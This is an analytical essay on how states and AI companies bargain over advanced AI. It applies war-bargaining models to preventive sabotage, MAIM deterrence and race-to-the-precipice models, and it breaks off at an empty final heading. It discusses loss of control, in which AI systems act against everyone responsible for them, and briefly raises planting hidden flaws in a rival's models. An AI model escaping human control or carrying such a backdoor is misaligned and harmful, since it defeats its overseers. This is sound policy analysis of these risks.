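# Bargaining and the distribution of power during a rapid transition to advanced AI

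## Who bargains over advanced AI, and what makes a bargaining position strong

Governments, companies and citizens bargain over how fast advanced AI systems improve, who controls them and who gets what they produce. Some of this bargaining takes place in formal talks, but much of it is tacit. For example, one government restricts exports, another builds its own factories, and each adjusts to what the other could do next. Most of the tools for studying this bargaining come from research on war, where political scientists have long asked how states divide something they both want when either could fight for it.

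*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does most AI research, causing progress to speed up sharply. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) points out that Trump administration officials say "superintelligence" when they mean AI in general. The narrower sense is more useful here because bargaining becomes hard when AI might move from human level to far beyond it within a few years.

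### The parties and the stakes

The United States and China matter most among states because their companies build the strongest systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two would work together against shared risks while competing for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Other states have smaller AI industries, but some make equipment or chips that both countries need, and some have nuclear weapons.

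AI companies own the models and know things about them that governments do not. They also do not always side with their home government. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the leading laboratories to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The staff of these companies are a separate party, because they know the methods and can resign, refuse or speak out. The public can vote, protest and withhold its cooperation.

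These parties bargain over four things:

- The pace of development. An agreed slowdown needs *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.
- Control of the systems: who may use the most capable models and for what. Everyone also has an interest in avoiding *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the intentions of everyone responsible for them, in a way that nobody can reverse.
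- Shares of the gains, whether as profits, taxes, cheap access or ownership.
- Security from one another. A government that trusts AI to stay under human control may still fear the humans who control it.

A party can trade one of these for another. A leading state might accept a slower pace in return for a larger share of the gains, and a trailing state might give up some of its claim to those gains for a guarantee that nobody will attack it. So it is reasonable, as a first step, to treat them together as a single stake that the parties divide.

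### A model of the division

A party's outcome in a negotiation depends on its *fallback*, which is what it could expect without negotiating. *Leverage* is the ability to improve one's own fallback or worsen another party's. The standard way to make these ideas exact comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war is destructive and both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to the division they end up with after fighting.

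His model has two sides, A and B, and a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Conflict causes a loss of *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the stake. A's fallback is therefore *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*. Suppose someone proposes to give A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to conflict if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, or equivalently if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. The divisions that both sides prefer to conflict, those giving A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever conflict causes a loss to either side.

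Suppose A is well ahead, with *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15. A can expect 0.75 from conflict and B can expect 0.05. Conflict would destroy the remaining 0.20. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.75 to 0.95.

Fearon's argument stops at the existence of the range and does not settle where in it the parties will end up. The usual benchmark for that comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that the parties pick the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. He derived the rule from a few conditions: the parties leave nothing on the table, two parties in identical positions get the same, the units in which each measures its own satisfaction make no difference, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the outcome. In the example the product is (*x* − 0.75) × (0.95 − *x*), which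 is largest at the midpoint, *x* = 0.85. Each side then gains 0.10 over its fallback. For this model the general formula is

*x* = *p* + (*b* − *a*) / 2.

The side that conflict would hurt less receives more than its chance of winning alone would give it. A has a 0.80 chance of winning but receives 0.85, because conflict would hurt B three times as much as A. If conflict would hurt both sides equally, A would receive 0.80.

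The Nash solution is only a benchmark, because the split also depends on the bargaining procedure. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could demand almost 0.95, but if B could make that offer, A would have to settle for a little over 0.75. The procedure can therefore change A's share by nearly the full cost of conflict. The formula is still useful for comparing sources of strength, since adding 0.10 to A's chance of winning raises its share by 0.10, while adding 0.10 to B's costs raises A's share by only 0.05.

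Fearon defines the costs of fighting relative to the value of the prize, so the same physical damage counts for less when more is at stake. In his example, two people bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If the prize rises to $1,000 and the cost stays at $20, each expects $480 from fighting, and the acceptable splits give each person between $480 and $520. That range is 4% of the prize, down from 40%. A party that regards superintelligence as the largest prize in history will see a narrow range of acceptable deals unless it also expects conflict to be catastrophic. Acceptable deals still exist, but the parties have to set the terms more precisely to reach one.

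The result requires three assumptions, which Fearon considered mild: there is a true value of *p*, even if the parties estimate it differently; the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the stake is divisible. The second assumption seems less safe for AI than for territory, because a leader who thinks second place is worth almost nothing will value half the stake at much less than half the whole, and may prefer a gamble to any split on offer. On the third, Fearon observed that parties can usually split an awkward stake by adding money or other issues to the deal, and Powell (2006) argued that failures that seem to come from indivisible stakes are really failures to make binding promises.

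Fearon also explicitly assumes that each state is a single decision-maker. If a president or chief executive stands to gain from a conflict while soldiers, shareholders or citizens bear the losses, the leader's *a* is smaller than that of the country or company as a whole.

### What goes into *p*, *a* and *b*

In Fearon's paper, conflict means war. Between AI rivals, it can also mean sabotage, an embargo or an unrestrained race. In those cases, *p* is A's chance of coming out ahead.

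Computing power is the easiest part of *p* to count. The compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Whoever controls the supply of chips can slow this growth for others. Rediff reported that Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit of November 19, 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the model, such a restriction is an attempt to raise *p* by holding the rival back.

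Like chips, talent affects *p*, because researchers develop better algorithms. These have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, according to figures MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. But talent is much harder to hold on to than processors, because researchers change employers and secrets leak.

A state that can break into a competitor's data centres, or bomb them, strengthens its bargaining position by lowering the competitor's chance of winning and raising its costs. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's analysis of whether AI could let one actor dominate the rest, describes advanced AI projects as quite exposed to both kinds of attack at present. This exposure gives a trailing state more leverage than its own models alone would give it. The threat of retaliation limits that leverage, because an attacker that expects a counterstrike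 has to weigh the damage it would suffer.

When two economies depend on each other for trade, a break hurts both, so the costs of conflict, *a* and *b*, are high and the bargaining range is wide. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that American policy is to "de-risk, not to decouple". In the model, de-risking lowers one side's cost of conflict, which strengthens its bargaining position but leaves less room for agreement. Suppose A finds other suppliers and cuts its cost from 0.05 to 0.01 while B's stays at 0.15. A's share under the Nash solution rises from 0.85 to 0.87, but the bargaining range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16.

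AI affects more than these inputs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, divides AI's effects into three groups: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources that support national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment. The first two fit fairly easily into *p*, *a* and *b*. The static model leaves out the ability to understand the environment because it takes these values as given, but that ability determines how well a government can estimate them.

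### Decisive strategic advantage

One side's lead could grow until there is nothing left to bargain about. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep that position. In the model, this corresponds to *p* = 1 and *a* = 0, so A can expect the entire stake from conflict and no offer from B is worth accepting. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* describes it as complete world domination, while Pimpale requires only that an actor be able to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and plausibly be willing to do so.

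The condition about willingness has a historical basis. In the late 1940s only the United States had atomic weapons, and several senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up. Pimpale recounts that the idea never got past a strategy exercise, and that President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths. In the model's terms, *p* may have been high, but *a* was never close to zero.

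People disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain one, whether by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons or disabling its rivals' nuclear forces. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance is below 10%, since almost none of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably remove an opponent's ability to strike back. Both numbers are personal judgments, and the disagreement centres on nuclear deterrence, which works as long as a victim can survive a first strike, is willing to retaliate and can do damage that the attacker cares about. The holder of a decisive advantage has to remove at least one of these conditions, with enough confidence to risk its own cities. That takes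 physical systems such as sensors, interceptors or drones, which somebody has to build and test and which may not work the first time.

The speed of AI progress also affects bargaining positions. If one project went from human level to far beyond it in days, its rivals would have no time to respond. Pimpale expects the present kind of AI to take months to years to make that jump, during which several projects would be improving side by side and a commanding lead would be harder to gain. But rivals' beliefs may affect bargaining as much as the facts do. A government that thinks its competitor is about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to launch a *preventive attack* (an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later), even if the competitor would never have gained that advantage.

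### How fast positions are changing

A *power shift* is a change over time in what each party could win by force or by acting alone. How quickly AI could bring one about depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development, and the best evidence on that comes from a single company. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Four figures give the picture:

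- Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports.
- METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and calls that number uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.
- Employees who use the company's most capable internal model put themselves, on average, at about 12 times the productivity they would have without AI, again according to The Indian Express.
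- Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, by the company's own count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The last two figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to progress. If staff really got twelve times as much done and models improved in proportion, the benchmark trend should have steepened by far more than a factor of 1.9. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, so much of the gap probably exists because staff overestimated how much they got done. The newest internal model has also had little time to affect the scores, which may explain some of the gap.

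The estimate of 1.9 is itself uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

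None of this shows a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in the models would repeatedly speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single change in slope fits a one-time gain as well as it fits the start of a runaway process. CNA reports that METR also judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic itself said "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its successor.

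Some evidence points the other way. The self-reported productivity gain doubled within a few months, and METR thinks AI's contribution to the acceleration has been growing. Anthropic set its early warning threshold at two years of progress in one year, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

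Even a one-time doubling of the pace of AI progress would matter for bargaining. If one developer is six months ahead of another and both speed up by a factor of 1.9, the lead is still six months, but it now represents more than eleven months of progress at the old rate. Equal acceleration can therefore widen the gap in capability, and with it the gap between what each side could fall back on without a deal.

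Diplomacy does not speed up to match. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969 and produced signed agreements in May 1972. At 1.9 times the old pace, those two and a half years would contain almost five years of progress, so negotiators would finish with a balance of power quite different from the one they started with. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the changes of the past century arriving ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and far riskier. Because technology can accelerate while human deliberation and institutional schedules do not, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if the parties work on them before an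 intelligence explosion begins.

### Why a deal can still fail

If there is always some division that both sides prefer to conflict, a failure to agree needs an explanation, and Fearon finds two that hold up well for rational parties. One is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misstate them to get better terms. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later be able, and tempted, to break it. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the deal is signed, and costs are the same as in the earlier example, the bargaining range moves from 0.45–0.65 to 0.75–0.95, and no share for A lies in both ranges.

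## Why a fast shift in power can prevent a deal

If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, no fixed division of the stake will suit both sides before and after the change. They may still reach a deal if the division changes too, with B taking most of the stake while it is still strong and accepting less later. This fails only if B's coming loss is too large for A to make up in advance. A two-period model shows how large the loss must be.

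### A model with two periods

The two periods, today and tomorrow, each have a stake worth 1, and whoever wins a conflict today takes both stakes. The declining side would win with probability *p* today but only *p* − *d* tomorrow, so *d* is the size of the power shift. Fighting on either day reduces its payoff by *c*.

If the declining side attacks today, it can expect 2*p* − *c*. If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole of today's stake, which is 1. Tomorrow the rising side has no reason to offer more than the declining side could get by fighting then, which is *p* − *d* − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (*p* − *d* − *c*), and attacking is better if

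*p* + *d* > 1.

The cost of fighting cancels out of the comparison because it makes an attack today less attractive and weakens the declining side's position tomorrow by the same amount.

Suppose the declining side's current chance of winning is *p* = 0.7 and fighting reduces its payoff by *c* = 0.1. If its chance will fall to 0.1, attacking now is worth 1.3 and waiting is worth at most 1.0, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.5, attacking is still worth 1.3 but waiting can be worth up to 1.4, so a deal is possible. A deal is also possible when A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because B's chance starts at *p* = 0.5 and falls by *d* = 0.3, and *p* + *d* is less than 1.

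The war in the first case is a waste for both sides. If the rising side also loses 0.1 by fighting, it expects only 0.5 from a war today. Both sides would do better with a split of 1.4 to the declining side and 0.6 to the rising side. To carry out this deal, the rising side would have to hand over all of today's stake and another 0.4 tomorrow, when the declining side could get nothing by fighting. The rising side can promise the 0.4, but tomorrow it will have no reason to hand it over, and the declining side knows this.

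In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell traced three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks by a side that would gain from striking first, and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power. Computing power is one such issue, because a state that accepts a limit on its AI chips also weakens its position in every later negotiation.

### Costs, slow shifts and sabotage

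The condition changes if fighting costs more now than later. If the cost is *c*₁ today and *c*₂ tomorrow, the declining side attacks only if *p* + *d* is greater than 1 + *c*₁ − *c*₂.

Nuclear weapons can create a large gap between the two costs. A side that attacks today risks retaliation, but if it waits and faces a hopeless war tomorrow, it can give in without fighting. In the example where its chance of winning falls to 0.1, giving in tomorrow leaves it with nothing, so waiting is still worth 1.0. Attacking is worth 1.4 − *c*₁, which is better only if *c*₁ is below 0.4. Most governments would consider the loss of several cities worse than a cost of 0.4, but a government that sees submission as equivalent to destruction might not.

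The model so far also assumes that tomorrow matters as much as today. If everything after today is instead worth *T* times as much as today, the declining side attacks when *p* + *Td* is greater than 1 (again with equal costs). With *T* = 9 and *p* = 0.7, a fall from 0.7 to 0.66 is enough to cause an attack. Even by conceding all of today's stake, the rising side can add only 0.3 to the 0.7 that the declining side already expects from it, while a loss of 0.04 in each of nine later periods adds up to 0.36.

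Krainin (2015) studied shifts in power that continue over many periods and found that even relatively slow but persistent ones can cause preventive war, which may come only after a delay. So a gradual transition to superintelligence is not automatically safe, and a few peaceful years at the start would not prove it safe. Future payoffs could also matter a great deal in bargaining over AI, since whoever gains a decisive strategic advantage keeps it.

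A preventive attack can be much smaller than a war, however. Suppose the declining side can sabotage its rival at a cost of *k*, including any retaliation, with a probability *q* of stopping the power shift. If the sabotage works, the declining side keeps its chance of *p* tomorrow and is better off by *d*, so sabotage is worthwhile if *qd* is greater than *k*. When the declining side's chance will fall from 0.7 to 0.5, war is a mistake, but sabotage that works half the time is worthwhile at any cost below 0.1. If AI does cause a dangerous power shift, sabotage is therefore a more likely response than open war.

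The argument so far takes the shift as given, although states usually choose to become stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains a result by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. If a rival can fully observe a military investment that takes time to add strength, the investing state expects to be attacked before it benefits, so it doesn't invest. War therefore requires the rival to be uncertain whether a power shift is under way. AI fits this result only partly, because satellites can detect a data centre but not the algorithms running in it. Companies also develop AI for profit, so a government could gain a large military advantage it never sought.

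### What China would have to believe

The United States is ahead in AI, so most writers ask whether China would attack to stop it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks this question into three premises. The same reasoning would apply if China took the lead. It could also apply to Russia, which has more reason to resort to sabotage because it has little hope of competing in AI.

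The first premise is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. In the model, *p* − *d* would be close to zero. The main argument is that once AI automates AI research, a small American lead could grow into military dominance. An American superintelligence that escaped human control would be no better for China. American companies also probably could not hide their progress from China's capable spies.

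The main argument against the first premise is nuclear deterrence. China can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even an almost perfect attack on its launchers could leave it with dozens of warheads. Chinese experts also seem more sceptical than American ones that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might fail to see the danger in time. The speed of progress also matters, since a transition lasting days would leave China no time to react and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China would have both a reason and the time to act in a transition lasting months to years, and gives the first premise about a 70% chance of being true.

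The second premise is that China would then act and set American AI development back by at least six months. Its options range from cyberattacks and cutting power lines to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the United States. China would have a strong motive, because a United States with a decisive advantage could ignore any earlier promise to respect Chinese sovereignty. But Delaney points out that a decisive advantage makes victory nearly certain but doesn't make it easy, so the United States might still decide that coercing China was not worth the trouble.

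China might hold back for several reasons. It would fear retaliation, and strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, although norms can change quickly and would matter less if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. China might also have no obvious moment to act, because American companies could keep adding computing power in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. Finally, China might expect to catch up by copying American methods or stealing the models. This last reason matters most in the model, because if China can follow closely, *d* is small and China has little to prevent. But China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same models. Delaney puts the probability of the second premise at about 60%.

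The third premise, also at about 60%, is that the United States would back down. The American public has little interest in world dominance and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return, because a government frightened enough to attack should be willing to slow down too. But American hawks might see any concession as weakness, and officials might assume that China was bluffing because many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. Development could also continue in underground or widely scattered data centres.

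Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. This is different from the chance of war. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). A wider war would be most likely in that case, but the United States could also absorb the damage and continue developing AI.

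Delaney notes that the premises also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects a violent response, and the United States may decide not to race if it expects sabotage.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a proposed strategy on that last possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They argue that this is already the default, because AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still be open to sabotage during construction.

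MAIM gives the trailing side leverage by reducing what the leader can expect without a deal. Suppose the leader expects to end up with 0.9 of the stake if nobody interferes and 0.3 if sabotage succeeds. If sabotage has an even chance of success, the leader can expect an average of 0.6 from racing, so it should accept any reliable agreement that offers more. The most the trailing side can hope for from a deal therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using this leverage to obtain inspections, which would let states tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services without relying on spies alone.

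If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, as in Debs and Monteiro's result. But the trailing side has to be able to see what the leader is doing. This is the central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easier than critics suppose, since one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would expose the internal communications of most AI companies. Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to oppose the highest level of security at AI laboratories, because it would keep foreign governments from seeing what the laboratories are doing. However, weak security would also help criminals and terrorists steal the models, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

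Even a government with good information would have to decide when to act. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Fully automated AI research is an obvious candidate for the red line, but it would arrive gradually. Even the developer might struggle to tell when it had crossed the line, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

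In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics by restating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Delaney draws on this exchange and gives two more specific replies. First, an unclear threat can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before it is shot down, but Russia would surely be bolder if it knew its aircraft would never be shot down. Second, a state can show its limits by starting with small attacks, which leaves time to negotiate before the conflict escalates.

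The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring, because a mistake over AI could do far more harm than the loss of a plane and its crew. It could start a war between nuclear powers that each believe their survival is at stake. Covert sabotage also poses a problem for the second reply. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide. But if engineers cannot tell an attack from a bug, the attack may slow the project but does not work as a warning. To warn the victim, the attacker has to reveal what happened, which gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

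MAIM also depends on keeping such exchanges limited. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert interference with training, then rises to open cyberattacks and later physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They want rivals to agree on what the steps mean, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities and governments to agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

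In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the research institute RAND, rejects the comparison between MAIM and Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence made striking first pointless because each side could hit back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. He expects that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

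Delaney answers the point about targets by arguing that computing power is still very centralised. Both points could be right, since destroying a country's AI industry requires hitting far more sites than interrupting its largest training run. A limited attack may also be enough if it undermines trust. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use them for military purposes.

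MAIM therefore looks more plausible as a way to gain time than as a lasting arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use it to develop verification. Verification would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but the leading state has to agree to inspections while the threat of sabotage still works.

### How likely is a preventive war?

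Estimates of the danger differ mainly because people disagree about how large and sudden the power shift would be. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak of RAND, is at the low end. Shifts in the balance of power are one of the six ways it examines.

Fearon, whose work is the basis of the model, also doubts that AI would produce the extreme shift that makes preventive war attractive. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways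 to deliver them. If he is right, a trailing nuclear power might lose a great deal of wealth and influence but would still be too dangerous to invade. Its fallback would stay well above zero, and it would have little reason to attack first.

In the same collection, Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that is technically impossible. Brundage shares this worry. It is consistent with Mueller's article with Burdette and the others, because an unlikely war can still start by mistake. Fearon's argument therefore prevents war only if leaders in Beijing and Washington accept it.

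Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual and think that the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. These beliefs make a preventive attack unlikely for now, but they could change quickly if one country's models suddenly became much better than the other's.

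Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that power shifts had only sometimes led to war. Leaders of declining authoritarian states had tended to choose preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Schweller's finding is less reassuring for AI because the country now trailing is not a democracy. The study also predates the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many people regard as a preventive war by a democracy.

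Analysts disagree about whether faster progress would make war more likely. Brundage thinks racing is dangerous in itself because companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). She argues that a quicker and more open race could reduce the risk of miscalculation. The two-period model gives some support to both views. A faster shift means a larger *d* in each period, which makes attack more attractive, while a longer period of uncertainty gives each side more chances to misjudge *p* and *d*. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open, but racing gives both sides a reason to hide their best work.

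Mazarr's alternative to MAIM assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance will give either side total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind, and above all resilience. By resilience he means protecting society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents, and dispersing and hardening data centres so that nobody could hope to disable them.

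The promise not to attack is the weakest part because a state would be most tempted to break it when the power shift was largest. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Resilience is more useful because it works even if nobody keeps their promises. In the model, it makes an attack less attractive by lowering *q*, the chance that sabotage succeeds.

But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden data centres, because hardening would also let the leader race without fear of being stopped. Mazarr's approach makes more sense if progress is gradual, since the trailing side then has little to fear from a well-protected rival. If progress is fast, hardening could provoke an attack, because the trailing side would know it had to act before the work was finished.

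## How the risk of losing control changes the choice to race

In models of preventive war, one side wins and keeps the prize. A race to superintelligence might have no human winner, because the developers could lose control of the system they built. Both countries would then suffer, whichever was ahead, so a state might prefer to hold back even if it expected to win the race. But competition can raise the risk of losing control, since a developer in a hurry has less time to make its systems safe.

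### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when *e* = 1.

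Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin *m*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *z*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *z* − *m*, for an expected payoff of about *z* − *m*. Letting the leader win is worth *z*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The runner-up will therefore try to overtake unless *z* is at most *m*/*e*, and the leader has to cut its safety to that level to stay in front. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

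More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against the extra danger in cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer with five teams, so each team has less reason to be careful. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks and strong ones stay careful. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, because a weak team is less likely to come first.

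These results complicate Kreps's case for a more open race, because rivals who can see that they are close may take more risks with safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. In their model, however, some team always builds the AI, so the teams cannot choose to stop.

### A game with the option to hold back

Suppose two equal rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, sharing the gains 0.5, and being dominated 0. Losing control is worth −*L* to both. If one side races alone, it loses control with probability *s* and otherwise wins.

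Against a rival who holds back, holding back is worth 0.5. Racing is worth (1 − *s*) − *sL*, or 1 − *s*(1 + *L*). Holding back is therefore better if

*s* > 0.5 / (1 + *L*).

If loss of control is no worse than domination by the rival (*L* = 0), a state prefers to hold back only when the risk exceeds 50%. If loss of control is worse than domination by as much as winning is better than domination (*L* = 1), the threshold falls to 25%.

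What happens when both race depends on how the dangers combine. Suppose each project loses control independently with probability *s*, and one failure is enough to ruin both sides. If neither fails, each side has an even chance of winning. One side's payoffs with *L* = 1 are then:

| Risk *s* | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.215 |
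| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.265 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.46 |

When the risk of losing control is 10%, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is 40%, each side does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither needs a promise from the other.

At a 30% risk, each side does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, even though each side expects a 51% chance of disaster if both race. A race can happen even if neither side wants domination. Each may race only because it thinks the other will, and its preparations then confirm the other's fears.

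With *L* = 1, this range is narrow, from *s* = 0.25 to *s* = 0.33, but the trust required varies a lot within it. At *s* = 0.26, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will do the same, while at *s* = 0.30, 26% is enough. The upper limit depends on a second project adding a separate danger. If only the winner's system could escape control, and racing together were no riskier than racing alone, racing would always be the best reply to a racer.

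### When restraint is in a state's own interest

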